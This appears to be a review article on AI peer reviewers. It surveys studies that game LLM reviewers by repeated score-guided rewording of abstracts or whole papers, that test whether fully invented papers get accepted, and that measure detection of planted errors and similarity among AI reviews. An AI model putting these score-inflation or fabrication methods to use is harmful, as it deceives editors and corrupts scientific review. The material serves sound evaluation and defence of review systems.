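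The researchers define an acceptable rewording as one that expert reviewers would say leaves the paper's merit unchanged, but no human judged the abstracts. This matters most for the rewriting style, where the researchers told the LLM to make the abstract clearer and more precise as well as more persuasive, so an expert might also prefer some of those abstracts. The meaning-preserving style is better evidence, although an LLM, rather than a person, judged whether the meaning had stayed the same.

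### One rewording or the best of many

Rewording a paper once usually does not raise its score. In *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reworded the abstracts of 300 ICLR 2024 papers in six styles, using one fixed instruction for each. The styles included denser vocabulary and more emphasis on social value or the difficulty of the work. They tested each style on seven AI reviewers. In 36 of the 42 combinations, more papers lost points than gained them, and the average change ranged from −0.22 to +0.01. Earlier studies had found similar drops when a paper overclaimed, which seemed to suggest that AI reviewers detect and penalise hype.

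Rewording raised scores more when the author could try repeatedly. The team tested this on 93 of the papers and three of the reviewers with a search system called SCOPE, which uses the last score to choose the next style and keeps the best abstract it finds. After one try, the average change was +0.20, −0.10 and −0.06 on the three reviewers. After ten tries, it was +0.74, +0.89 and +0.69. These averages cover all 93 papers, including failures, so they aren't directly comparable with the 1.31 from the Oxford-led study.

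Part of that climb comes from taking the best of ten versions, which can never score lower than the first. The scores were repeatable, though, because Chen and colleagues had switched off the randomness in the reviewers' output. An author who found a high-scoring abstract would get the same score again from the same reviewer. They report no test of whether a different reviewer would also score it highly.

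The number of tries also seems to matter more than how cleverly the method searches. Chen and colleagues tested an older method that only paraphrases, without using persuasive styles. After ten tries, it gained 0.56, 0.74 and 0.36 points on the three reviewers. These gains were between half and four-fifths of SCOPE's, and on one reviewer the difference between the methods was not statistically significant. A version of SCOPE that picked its styles at random did about as well as the original on that reviewer and only slightly worse on the other two.

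The older method comes from Kaneko (2026), *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*. It gives the paraphrasing LLM earlier paraphrases of an abstract and their scores, so that the LLM can learn which wording scores higher. Kaneko collected 128 rejected papers for each of five AI conferences and ran a much longer search, with 32 rounds of eight paraphrases and eight reviews of each paraphrase. Under ICLR's instructions, the original papers scored 4.2 on average. Paraphrasing without feedback raised the average to 4.6, and the guided search raised it to between 5.2 and 6.4, depending on the paraphrasing LLM.

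With so many candidates, the winner's score is probably partly luck. Kaneko also ran a transfer test that helps correct for this, because a lucky score from one reviewer should not recur with another. Averaged over the five conferences, whose scales differ, the original papers scored 2.7, while the winning abstracts scored 4.2 to 4.5 with the reviewer that had guided the search and 3.2 to 3.8 with the others. Between a third and three-fifths of the gain carried over to the other reviewers. Some of the rest was probably luck, and some a fit to how one model scores.

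To check that the meaning had survived, Kaneko had three doctoral students compare 64 of the rewritten abstracts with the originals. The students rated the rewrites about 1.7 out of 2 for keeping the meaning, the same as plain paraphrases. Chen and colleagues asked 21 people with postgraduate degrees about six pairs of abstracts, and they judged the core content to be the same in 89% of their answers. Six pairs is a small sample, and neither group of readers was asked whether the new abstracts were better.

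### Why low scores rise and high scores fall

In their analysis of single rewordings, Chen and colleagues also split the papers at each reviewer's average score. Papers below the average usually scored higher after rewording, while those above it usually scored lower. They call this stratified vulnerability and treat it as a weakness that the overall averages had hidden.

Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. Low-scoring papers are more likely than others to have wording that happened to hurt their score, so any rewording, persuasive or not, would tend to raise it. Chen and colleagues believe they ruled this out by switching off the randomness in the reviewers. That removes differences between repeated reviews of the same text, but not the chance effects of changing the wording.

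The effect could be strong for GPT-4o-mini, one of the seven reviewers. Its average score for the original papers was 7.84 and its most common score was 8, so a below-average paper had at most a 7. The published rates imply that only about a sixth of the papers were in this group. With denser vocabulary, the share of these papers whose scores rose exceeded the share whose scores fell by 46 percentage points. Among above-average papers, the share whose scores fell was larger by 7 percentage points. A reviewer that gives almost every paper an 8 would produce much the same result after a harmless rewording, because a paper that first got a 7 would be likely to get an 8 the second time.

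Chen and colleagues do not report a control that splits the papers in the same way but rewords them with no persuasive aim. Without one, their result shows that scores depend on accidents of wording, but it does not show that weak papers are especially open to persuasion. The same doubt applies to the success rate of over 50% for papers that the reviewer in the Oxford-led study had first rejected. Averaging eight reviews removes much of the run-to-run noise from that result, but it does not remove the effect of the original wording on the scores.

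### Revising everything except the evidence

Yang and colleagues, whose average gain of 1.21 points came from revising presentation while the evidence stayed fixed, changed more than the abstract. Their system could freely rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, and could rephrase the methods and the analysis of results without changing the facts. In each of up to eight rounds, the system read three AI reviews of the current version, revised the paper in response, and kept the revision only if the new reviews were better.

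They counted a paper as a success only if its average score rose by at least one point, and 75.1% of the papers met that threshold. Unlike the Oxford-led team, they averaged gains over all the papers. The average gain was 1.47 points in Claude Sonnet 4's scores, 1.24 in Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 0.91 in GPT-5-mini's.

Chance is unlikely to explain this, because repeated reviews of the same paper had a standard deviation of only 0.10 to 0.28 points, depending on the model. The two Claude models ran at a setting that keeps their output nearly constant, so a conference that used default settings might see more variation.

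Yang and colleagues also ran simplified versions of other methods on a shared subset of papers, which makes for a fairer comparison than setting one published figure against another:

| Method | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4 | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite of the whole paper, as in laundering | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| Repeated rewording of the abstract, after Kaneko | +0.46 | +0.27 |
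| Repeated revision of the whole paper with a fixed set of edits | +0.90 | +0.55 |
| Yang and colleagues' full system | +1.53 | +1.02 |

Rewriting once and editing only the abstract each gained less than half a point. Most of the larger gain required both repeated feedback and access to the whole paper. The abstract method had fewer chances to improve, with eight rounds of three candidates compared with Kaneko's 32 rounds of eight. Even so, an author who keeps revising probably has more to gain from editing the whole paper than from editing only the abstract.

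The revised papers also kept some of their gains when a different model reviewed them. On a test subset, scores rose by an average of 1.42 points when the same model guided the revisions and did the final review, and by 0.88 when a different model did the review. The smallest gain was 0.13 points, for papers revised with GPT-5-mini and reviewed by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Papers revised with Sonnet 4.5 gained more when reviewed by Sonnet 4 (1.93) than by Sonnet 4.5 (1.20), so some reviewers seem to raise their scores more readily, whichever model guided the changes.

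Polishing the prose was among the less useful edits. The system kept 28% of the revisions that included polishing, compared with 45% to 49% of those that changed how the paper discussed its results or placed itself among earlier work. AI reviewers also responded more reliably to edits that played up a paper's strengths than to edits that defended its weaknesses. In 86% of rounds the new reviews described the strengths more favourably, but in 32% they treated the weaknesses as more serious than before.

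In one case, the score of a paper that tested five methods on two datasets rose from 3 to 6. The first AI review included the criticism that two datasets were too few for a leading conference. The revision described the same two datasets as complementary, and the next review repeated that description as praise while keeping a milder form of the criticism.

It is less certain how well the evidence stayed fixed. Three people compared 30 pairs of original and revised papers without knowing which was which, and by the team's own criterion only 20 pairs kept the same scientific content. Experimental set-ups scored 1.93 out of 2 for staying the same, but conclusions and main claims scored only 0.97. The researchers attribute the low scores to framing and conclude that the science had not changed. But a main claim is part of a paper's content, and the claims had evidently shifted in many of these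 papers.

Their case study has a similar problem. In the second review, the reviewer dropped a complaint that the paper didn't analyze how much computation was required. It had reason to, because the revision had added that analysis to the discussion. So the 1.21-point gain doesn't measure the effect of wording alone. Presentation can still account for much of it, and a careful reviewer should notice when claims go beyond the evidence.

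Rewording also seems to raise scores only up to a point. When a paper's main weakness was a missing experiment, for example because it had tested on only one dataset, its score levelled off at about 5.0 to 5.5, below ICLR's acceptance threshold of 6. The AI reviewers still gave some weight to what was missing. Most of the improvement came in the first few rounds.

The four designs differ enough that their headline gains need separate labels:

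| Study | Text changed | Versions tried per paper | Gain on a scale of about 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | Abstract | 20 in each of three styles, 40 in one case | 0.88 to 1.31, successes only |
| Chen and colleagues | Abstract | Up to 10 | 0.69 to 0.89, all papers |
| Kaneko | Abstract | About 256 | 1.0 to 2.2, all ICLR papers |
| Yang and colleagues | Everything but the evidence | Up to 8 | 0.91 to 1.47, all papers |

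Kaneko's gains are the largest, but he included only papers that his AI reviewers had scored below half the maximum. Some of those scores would have risen after any rewording, as the 0.4-point gain from plain paraphrasing suggests.

### Whether an inflated AI review sways people

When people make a conference's decisions, a higher AI score can affect the outcome only if it influences them. Li, Zhang and colleagues write that inflated reviews could lead area chairs to accept papers they would otherwise reject, but they did not show the reviews to any area chairs. Neither did Kaneko, Chen and colleagues or Yang and colleagues. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 230 sources in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* and concluded that there is still little evidence that manipulation changes official decisions.

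The closest evidence comes from AI-assisted reviews not known to have been manipulated. According to Wang and colleagues, Russo Latona and colleagues estimated that at least 15.8% of the reviews at ICLR 2024 involved AI. Those reviews were slightly more lenient than other reviews of the same paper. Papers that received an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers that did not, and the difference was 4.9 points for borderline papers.

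This shows that a lenient review can accompany a better outcome, but not that it persuaded anyone. Each of these reviews came from an official reviewer whose score counted towards the decision, so a higher score could help the paper even if the area chair ignored the text. The researchers also had to infer from the writing which reviews involved AI, and they may have missed differences between the matched papers. An extra AI review with no vote, given to an area chair as background, might have much less influence.

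Researchers could test this directly by giving area chairs the same paper and human reviews, adding at random either the AI review of the original or the AI review of the reworded version, and comparing the recommendations. It would help to vary whether the area chairs see the AI score or only the text, because the two can disagree. In 16% of the rounds in which Yang and colleagues raised a paper's score, the AI reviews also became harsher about its weaknesses. An area chair who read those reviews closely might think less of the paper despite its higher score.

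## Tests with planted errors and invented results

The rewording experiments show that AI reviewers respond to presentation, but Wang and colleagues point out that these experiments don't show whether the new wording was manipulative or just clearer. Planting errors avoids this problem because the experimenters know what a good review should mention. The share of planted errors that a reviewer finds is its detection rate. Experimenters can also give the reviewer a clean copy and see how often it raises false alarms, which are objections to things that are right.

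Naturally occurring errors are harder to use in this way. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi and colleagues used an LLM to count errors in published AI papers, but such a count leaves out the errors the model missed.

### Papers with no experiments behind them

The rewriting model in the laundering experiment sometimes invented a result. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, tested papers in which every result was invented. Their system used GPT-5 to propose 25 topics in AI research and write papers on them without running any experiments, using figures and tables drawn from made-up data. It produced four papers per topic in each of six set-ups, or about 100 per set-up. Five set-ups used one kind of deception each: extraordinary gains over earlier methods, comparisons chosen to make the method look good, the appearance of statistical rigour, very polished presentation, or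 a proof with a hidden gap. The sixth combined all five. The system never saw reviews, so it could not tailor the papers to the reviewers.

Three models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed each paper, and the team averaged their overall scores. To decide which scores should count as acceptance, the team ran the same panel on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. A cut-off of 7 gave an acceptance rate closest to ICLR's, which was about 32%. The team also used a looser cut-off of 6.67. They estimated that real papers with that score or higher had at least a 50% chance of being accepted by people.

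At the stricter cut-off, the panel accepted between 32% and 67% of the invented papers, depending on the set-up. At the looser one, it accepted between 49% and 82%. Papers that reported extraordinary gains were accepted most often at both. The abstract gives the 82% figure, but even at 32%, the least successful kind of invented paper was accepted about as often as a real ICLR submission. The two cut-offs are also close together, because the average of three whole-number scores moves in steps of a third, making 6.67 the next possible average below 7. In each set-up, between 15% and 18% of the papers averaged 6.67, so one more point from one reviewer would have brought them to the stricter cut-off.

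GPT-5 then read the reviews and recorded which ones raised doubts about the paper's integrity. At least one reviewer raised such doubts for 31% to 52% of the papers. Nearly all of them came from o3. The other two models each raised them for at most about 8% of the papers in any set-up.

AI reviewers that doubted a paper often recommended accepting it anyway. o3 gave acceptance-level scores to between 26% and 52% of the papers it doubted, depending on the set-up. For o4-mini, the share reached 100% in three set-ups, but each time it was based on only a handful of papers. Jiang and colleagues conclude that integrity concerns are only weakly connected to scores. Judging by their figures, o3's doubts probably did lower its scores, though often not enough to prevent an acceptance-level score. In five of the six set-ups, the share of doubted papers that o3 scored at acceptance level was smaller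 than the share of papers that the whole panel accepted at the stricter cut-off. For papers with extraordinary gains, o3's share was 33% and the panel's was 67%. This is only a rough check, because it compares one model with a panel of three.

Telling the reviewers to look for fabrication did not solve the problem. When the team tried this on 50 invented papers and 50 real ICLR submissions, the share of papers that drew an integrity concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted at the stricter cut-off also rose, from 28% to 44%. The team did not report results for real and invented papers separately, so some of the extra acceptances may have been real papers that deserved it.

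No human reviewed the invented papers, and people might have missed the made-up numbers too. A reader can, however, find a hidden gap in a proof on the page. At the stricter cut-off, the panel accepted 35% of the papers with such a gap. But Jiang and colleagues measured whether reviewers raised doubts about integrity, not whether they had found the gap.

### Flaws that a reader can find on the page

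Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, planted flaws that a careful reader could detect from the paper alone. They took 133 accepted papers from AI and language-processing conferences and had an LLM change a finding, conclusion or result so that it no longer followed from the rest of the paper. Some of the 391 flawed versions presented a correlation as a cause, and others claimed an improvement that no experiment supported. Because any edit can change an AI review, they also made 540 versions with harmless changes, such as British spelling, a different layout or small language mistakes.

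Dycke and Gurevych then compared the review of each version with the review of the original. A reviewer that noticed the flaws should have made more comments on soundness and fewer positive comments, and given a lower score. None of the 12 AI reviewers reacted significantly more to the flaws than to the harmless edits on any of these measures. The method could detect a reaction, since the difference was significant on all three measures when they simulated a reviewer that named each flaw and lowered its score.

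This result concerns averages, so individual reviews may still have caught a flaw. The harmless edits also changed the reviews so much that a modest reaction to a flaw would be hard to see. Depending on the AI reviewer, the reviews of the original and of a harmless version shared only 27% to 57% of their points. The reviewers ran on models such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, which are well behind those of 2026.

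Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 submissions to ICLR 2026 and checked directly whether the reviews named them. He left evidence against each error in the paper. For example, an abstract might claim a 2.5-fold speed-up while the results still reported 2.25. Two older models with downloadable weights, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors. A one-sentence instruction to cross-check the paper's claims raised this to 22.2%.

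Under the ordinary instructions, neither model ever noticed that a paper had reversed the direction of a trend. Adding the figures to the text made detection worse, even though some errors were in descriptions of figures. Half of the reviews based on text alone described figures the models had not received.

### What newer models catch

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, found much higher detection rates with newer models. The rates varied so much between models that a good result for one AI reviewer is little reason to trust another. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested 12 reviewing systems. Given the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors in astrophysics, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Replacing the sentence with 978 lines of detailed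 instructions raised Claude to 53% and Gemini to 37% but hardly changed GPT-5.5. In machine learning the long instructions helped all three, and GPT-5.5 reached 81%, the highest rate in the study. Two small models built for reviewing found less than 3% in either field.

Purpose-built systems also vary widely in how many errors they find. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields and ran the strongest models on 24 of the papers. GPT-5.5 did best when run inside OpenAIReview, finding 71.6% of the errors. OpenAIReview is an open-source program from the University of Chicago, where the study's lead author works. It checks a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary of what it has read. With a single prompt instead of the program, GPT-5.5 found 59.8%. Reviewer3, a commercial product, found only 26.5%,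 partly because it reports just a few high-priority problems per paper.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) reports similar results for psychology papers. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten papers, and the best system, again GPT-5.5, caught 71 of them.

| Study | Papers with planted errors | Detection rate, lowest to highest | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alharbi | 55, machine learning | 12% with ordinary instructions, 22% when told to verify | Not reported |
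| Zubeldia and colleagues | 30, astrophysics and machine learning | 1% to 81% | 1% to 23% of complaints about clean papers, leaving out the two small models |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 24, eight fields | 12% to 72% | Not measured |
| Litvak | 10, psychology | 30% to 71% | Not measured |

Some kinds of error are much harder to find than others. The best combination in the Chicago study found 85% of the flaws in experimental design or analysis and 83% of the false claims, but only 47% of small changes to formulas, such as a flipped sign. In the astrophysics papers, the hardest errors were statements that misrepresented a cited work. Skepthical, a reviewing system that Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, downloads the cited papers. It found 47% of these errors, and no other system found more than 27%. One of those systems, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, could also have looked up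 the cited papers but never did.

Omissions may be the hardest errors to catch, because a reviewer has to know what the paper should contain to notice that something is missing. Every system in Litvak's test missed the same seven errors, and all seven were deletions. In one paper he removed the details of pre-registration, a public plan made before the study, and the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, the authors could have left out results that did not suit them.

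Different models miss different errors, so combining them helps. Litvak's systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors. In the Chicago study, six models running inside OpenAIReview together found 83.3% of the errors, while the best single model found 71.6%. But combining reviews also adds together their false alarms, which neither study measured.

### Planted errors and real errors

Detection rates may be much lower for mistakes that authors actually make than for planted ones. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, tested the same reviewing system on both. They first used an LLM to plant 1,164 contradictions in 257 AI conference papers, some in a paper's main claims and others in minor details. Their system, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4 and reads the paper in three passes, found more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, counting a contradiction as found if any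 of four reviews mentioned it. The rate generally fell as the contradictions became less central.

The team then gave the system papers that authors had withdrawn from arXiv with a note explaining the error. Its reviews identified the same error in 16% of the papers, or 26% if a similar concern counted. The rate dropped partly because most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics, while the planted errors were in AI papers, and because some withdrawal notes were too vague to match with a review. The planted errors may also have been easier to spot. Human raters checked 50 planted contradictions and found that 34% did not fit well with the sentences around them. A drop this large is still a reason not to treat 70% or 80% as the chance of catching a real error.

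Experimenters also partly control how hard planted errors are to find. The models quickly found the errors in Litvak's first set, so he replaced them with subtler ones, and the score of 71 partly reflects that choice.

Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged 33 to be genuine, two harmless and five unclear. A reviewer that rightly ignores a harmless change still loses marks. If the same proportions held for all their planted errors, a perfect reviewer might score as little as 82.5%, and 71.6% would be closer to the maximum than it seems. The researchers also warn that scores could be biased upward, because an LLM wrote the errors and LLMs may notice each other's mistakes more easily than the ones that matter most to experts.

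### Human reviewers

People miss most planted errors too. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reported on a trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. The trial used three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, which is 29% to 33%. Few averages in this field come from so many reviewers. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critical essay on scientific publishing.

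The trial also tested short training courses, which made only a slight difference. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, similarly concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

The 30% and 71% come from different papers, errors and tasks, so they don't show that AI reviewers are twice as good as people. A person who finds one fatal flaw can recommend rejection and stop looking. The BMJ reviewers most often found biased randomisation, an unfair method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection named it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. An AI reviewer can easily list dozens of problems, which gives it many more chances to hit a planted one. None of these studies gave people and current models the same papers with planted errors, which is the comparison an editor would need.

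Tests with planted errors also focus on the topics AI reviewers write about most. Nguyen and colleagues compared human and AI comments on 70 real conference papers with no planted errors. Human reviewers wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as whether its idea was new. The AI systems wrote about two thirds of the comments on experiments and on mathematics. A lack of novelty is harder to plant than a wrong number, so the tests leave out much of what human reviewers contribute.

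### False alarms

A reviewer that objected to every sentence would find nearly every planted error, so a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on ten papers and caught 71 planted errors. Nobody checked whether the other comments were right, though they may have been, since the original papers had flaws of their own.

Zubeldia and colleagues did check for false complaints. They ran each system on clean copies of the papers and had other LLMs, with some help from software, judge its complaints. Leaving out the two small models, fewer than 9% of each system's complaints about the astrophysics papers were clearly false. In machine learning, the rate for single models with the long instructions was between 11.5% and 22.7%. Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.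 Skepthical had low rates in both fields (2.8% and 4.0%), but the software that judged the mathematical complaints was a component of Skepthical, which may have favoured it.

Users of OpenAIReview's public website voted down 283 comments, of which an LLM classified 109 as false alarms and another 49 as trivial. Users voted on only 2.5% of comments, so these figures do not show how common either problem is overall.

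### What the rates would mean for an editor

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, 100 of which contain a serious error, and uses an AI reviewer to decide which papers to examine closely. The editor needs to know how many of the flagged papers really are faulty. If d is the share of faulty papers that the reviewer flags, f the share of sound papers that it flags, and p the share of all papers that are faulty, then:

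share of flagged papers that are faulty = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

In Jiang and colleagues' fabrication test, o3 flagged 81.6% of the invented papers (d) and 44.9% of the real ones (f) when it both reviewed each paper and judged whether the paper was fabricated. At those rates it would flag about 82 of the journal's 100 faulty papers and 404 of its 900 sound ones. Only 17% of the flagged papers would be faulty, so the editor would have to examine about six papers to find each one with a serious error. The other 18 faulty papers would not be flagged.

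The researchers also had each model judge fabrication without writing a review. Applied to the same 1,000 papers, their rates give:

| AI reviewer | Faulty papers flagged, of 100 | Sound papers flagged, of 900 | Share of flagged papers that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, review and fabrication check | 82 | 404 | 17% |
| o3, fabrication check only | 98 | 756 | 11% |
| o4-mini, fabrication check only | 64 | 666 | 9% |
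| GPT-4.1, fabrication check only | 24 | 108 | 18% |

An editor could do better by picking papers at random than by using the o4-mini check, because 10% of all the papers are faulty. GPT-4.1 would create much less work but miss 76 of the 100 faulty papers.

Each of these rates comes from about 50 papers, so o3's false-alarm rate of 45% could easily be anywhere from 31% to 59%. The rates are also for 2025 models looking for wholly invented papers, which is a different task from finding one serious error in an honest paper.

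When errors are rarer, a smaller share of the flags is correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 papers were faulty, o3's review and check would flag eight of them along with about 445 sound papers, so fewer than 2% of the flagged papers would be faulty. With 100 faulty papers and a detection rate of 70%, close to the best rates for planted errors, at least half of the flagged papers would be faulty only if the false-alarm rate were below 8%.

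Zubeldia and colleagues counted false complaints rather than wrongly flagged papers, so their rates do not fit this formula, but they indicate the workload with a newer model. GPT-5.5 with the long instructions made 69 definite complaints about 15 clean machine-learning papers, and nine were clearly false. At that rate, 1,000 papers would draw about 4,600 complaints, about 600 of them clearly false. If each faulty paper had one serious error and GPT-5.5 caught 81% of those errors, as it did with the planted ones, the editor would have to find 81 serious errors among thousands of mostly valid or debatable complaints. An editor who held back every paper that drew a complaint would probably hold back most of the papers.

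The editor would therefore need the AI reviewer to put the most serious problems first. A benchmark by Xi, Rao and colleagues, *FLAWS* (2025), comes closest to testing this. Each of its 713 test cases is a paper with a planted error that undermines one of the paper's key claims, and the model has to rank the passages it identifies as wrong. Even the best model tested, GPT-5, included the planted error in its top ten only 39.1% of the time.

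## How alike AI reviews are, and how well their scores predict acceptance

Several AI reviewers together find more planted errors than one does, but only because they notice different things. Baumann and colleagues report that AI reviews resemble one another more than human reviews do, whether they discuss the same paper or different ones. They call this the hivemind effect and use it as evidence that AI reviewers fail the first of their two conditions, preserving the range of expert opinion.

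They looked for it in two sets of reviews. The first was the public record of ICLR 2026, with 75,800 reviews of 19,490 papers. A commercial detector had labelled 15,899 of those reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-written. The second set came from a simulation in which two models reviewed the 60 papers from the laundering experiment.

### Two measures of similarity

Both measures use the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two reviews. Within-paper similarity is the average over all pairs of reviews of one paper. Across-paper similarity is the average over all pairs with one review from each of two papers, averaged again over all pairs of papers.

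As an invented example, suppose paper P has three reviews and paper Q has two. The three pairs of reviews of P have similarities of 0.84, 0.80 and 0.79, so P's within-paper similarity is their average, 2.43 / 3 = 0.81. Pairing each review of P with each review of Q gives 3 × 2 = 6 pairs. If their similarities are 0.50, 0.46, 0.47, 0.45, 0.48 and 0.46, the across-paper similarity is 2.82 / 6 = 0.47. Both results are close to the real averages for human reviews. The within-paper similarity is much higher because reviews of the same paper share a subject.

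The across-paper formula printed in the study mistakenly divides the sum by only the number of reviews of the first paper. In the example, that would give 2.82 / 3 = 0.94, or 2.82 / 2 = 1.41 if Q came first. An average of cosine similarities can't exceed 1 and shouldn't depend on the order of the papers. All the published across-paper values lie between 0.46 and 0.66, which fits a plain average over all pairs, so the mistake is probably in the printed formula, not the calculations.

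### A small gap in real reviews

In the ICLR record, the average across-paper similarity was 0.486 for fully AI-written reviews and 0.467 for all the others, a small difference (Cohen's d = 0.29). If both sets of similarities follow bell curves, a random pair of fully AI-written reviews would be more alike than a random pair of other reviews about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

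Some of this gap comes from length. The AI reviews averaged 507 words and the others 424. When Baumann and colleagues kept only reviews of 261 to 672 words, about half of the gap disappeared: the averages were 0.480 and 0.471, and d fell to 0.14.

The study reports a t value of 3,218 for the full comparison, which greatly overstates the certainty. The AI reviews form about 126 million pairs and the others about 1.8 billion, and a d of 0.29 gives a t value of roughly that size only if every pair counts as a separate observation, the same flaw as in the test on rewritten papers. If the reviews rather than the pairs are independent, the worst case is a t value of about 23:

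0.29 / √(2/15,899 + 2/59,901) ≈ 23

Even that is too high, because many reviewers wrote several reviews and many probably used the same few models. Chance is still very unlikely to explain the overall gap.

The overlap between pairs matters more for the breakdown by field. Baumann and colleagues found a significant difference in all 21 of ICLR's subject areas, with d ranging from 0.02 in causal reasoning to 0.45 in infrastructure and systems. An effect of 0.02 is negligible and would probably not be significant in a test that accounted for the overlap.

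### How far to trust the detector's labels

The labels come from Pangram Labs, a company that sells AI-detection software. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) describes how the company's EditLens model sorted the reviews into five categories, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. On ICLR reviews from 2022, the model never labeled a fully human review as fully AI-generated. It found some AI involvement in more than half of the 2026 reviews. Baumann and colleagues therefore compared fully AI-written reviews with a mixture of human and AI-assisted ones, and they note that comparing against purely human reviews might show a larger gap.

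They also checked Pangram's labels against complaints by authors. In 159,775 public comments on the submissions, they found 58 cases in which authors accused a particular review of being AI-written. Pangram had labelled 50 of these reviews (86%) as fully AI-generated and two as fully human. Authors gave no concrete evidence for their accusations against the eight reviews that Pangram had not labelled fully AI-generated.

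This is reassuring about blatant cases, but 50 reviews are only 0.3% of those that Pangram labelled as fully AI. The public complaints are also an unusual sample, because authors complain about reviews that are obviously machine-written or bad, and ICLR had asked them to report such reviews confidentially. The labels may have influenced the complaints too, since Pangram published its label for every review in November 2025, while authors and reviewers were still in discussion, and an author could look up a review before accusing anyone. The check is also weak evidence about false alarms, because it starts from reviews that somebody already suspected.

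*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram on reviews of known origin. Pangram flagged none of the human-written reviews as AI and caught about 98% of those that a model had written alone. It also flagged 3.1% of human reviews that a model had only polished, and 92.6% of reviews in which a model had expanded a person's main points into full prose.

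Polishing can't account for much of the 21%. If reviewers had used a model to polish 30,000 of the ICLR reviews, an error rate of 3.1% would have added 930 wrong labels, or about 6% of the reviews in that 21%. Reviews that a model expanded from a reviewer's notes are a bigger uncertainty, because nobody knows how many reviewers work that way. At least some of the judgement in such a review is a person's, even if a model wrote every sentence. Saha and colleagues conclude that the 21% probably includes many reviews of this kind.

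Using a text detector to study how alike texts are is also somewhat circular. Pangram picks out reviews that read like AI writing, and such reviews will tend to read like one another, so part of the 0.019 gap may come from that selection. The simulation doesn't have this problem, because Baumann and colleagues generated the AI reviews themselves.

### Larger gaps in the simulation

GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each wrote one review of every original paper and one of every laundered paper, 240 reviews in all. Within-paper similarity is therefore the similarity between GPT's review of a paper and Claude's. The team compared the AI reviews with those the same 60 papers had received at ICLR, about four per paper.

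| Reviews | Within-paper similarity, full text | Criticisms and questions only |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR reviewers | 0.811 | 0.658 |
| AI, original papers | 0.882 | 0.835 |
| AI, laundered papers | 0.891 | 0.850 |

For the original papers, the AI reviews were 8.7% more alike than the human ones, with a d of 1.47. The second column comes from a rerun that left out the summary and the list of strengths. Any two summaries of the same paper will be similar, so removing them tests whether the effect comes only from boilerplate. Without those sections, the human reviews became much less alike, the AI reviews hardly changed, and d rose to 1.93. Leaving out the same sections of the real ICLR reviews raised d from 0.29 to 0.35. The AI reviewers' criticisms are therefore more alike than human criticisms, at least in how they read.

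Human reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.470. For reviews of the original papers, the average was 0.646 for GPT-5.1, or 37.4% higher than for humans, and 0.553 for Claude, or 17.6% higher. For laundered papers, the gaps grew to 39.8% for GPT-5.1 and 20.0% for Claude, which is not surprising, since the rewriting had made the papers themselves more alike.

These gaps are several times the 4.1% difference in the real reviews, and the set-up explains a lot of that. Every simulated review followed the same instructions, with the same headings in the same order and the same list of things to consider, whereas ICLR reviewers who used AI presumably chose their own models and wrote their own prompts. The simulated reviews were also very long, averaging 1,341 words, and two long reviews of one paper are likely to discuss many of the same things. Baumann and colleagues found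 only weak correlations between length and similarity, but they could not match such long reviews with human reviews of the same length. They acknowledge that the high within-paper similarity partly reflects their uniform set-up.

The across-paper comparison is also uneven, because it sets the similarity among one model's reviews against the similarity among reviews by different people. One person's reviews for a conference may also share habits and favourite complaints, but ICLR reviewers are anonymous, so the team couldn't group reviews by reviewer. The comparison is still informative for a conference that wants to run one model on every submission.

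However, the table may somewhat understate the difference between human and AI reviews, because the human comparison group seems to include reviews that Pangram had labelled as AI. The group has 238 reviews for 60 papers, which is about the conference's average per paper when all reviews are counted. Removing the fifth labelled as AI would have left about 190.

### Stock phrases

Baumann and colleagues then searched the reviews for repeated phrases. The words "if not, can you comment on" appeared in 13.3% of GPT-5.1's reviews, and "how does the method handle" appeared in 21.7% of Claude's. Questions like these fit almost any paper. In a random sample of 2,000 real reviews that Pangram labelled as AI, the most common phrase appeared in only 0.8%, compared with 0.5% in a sample of 2,000 other reviews.

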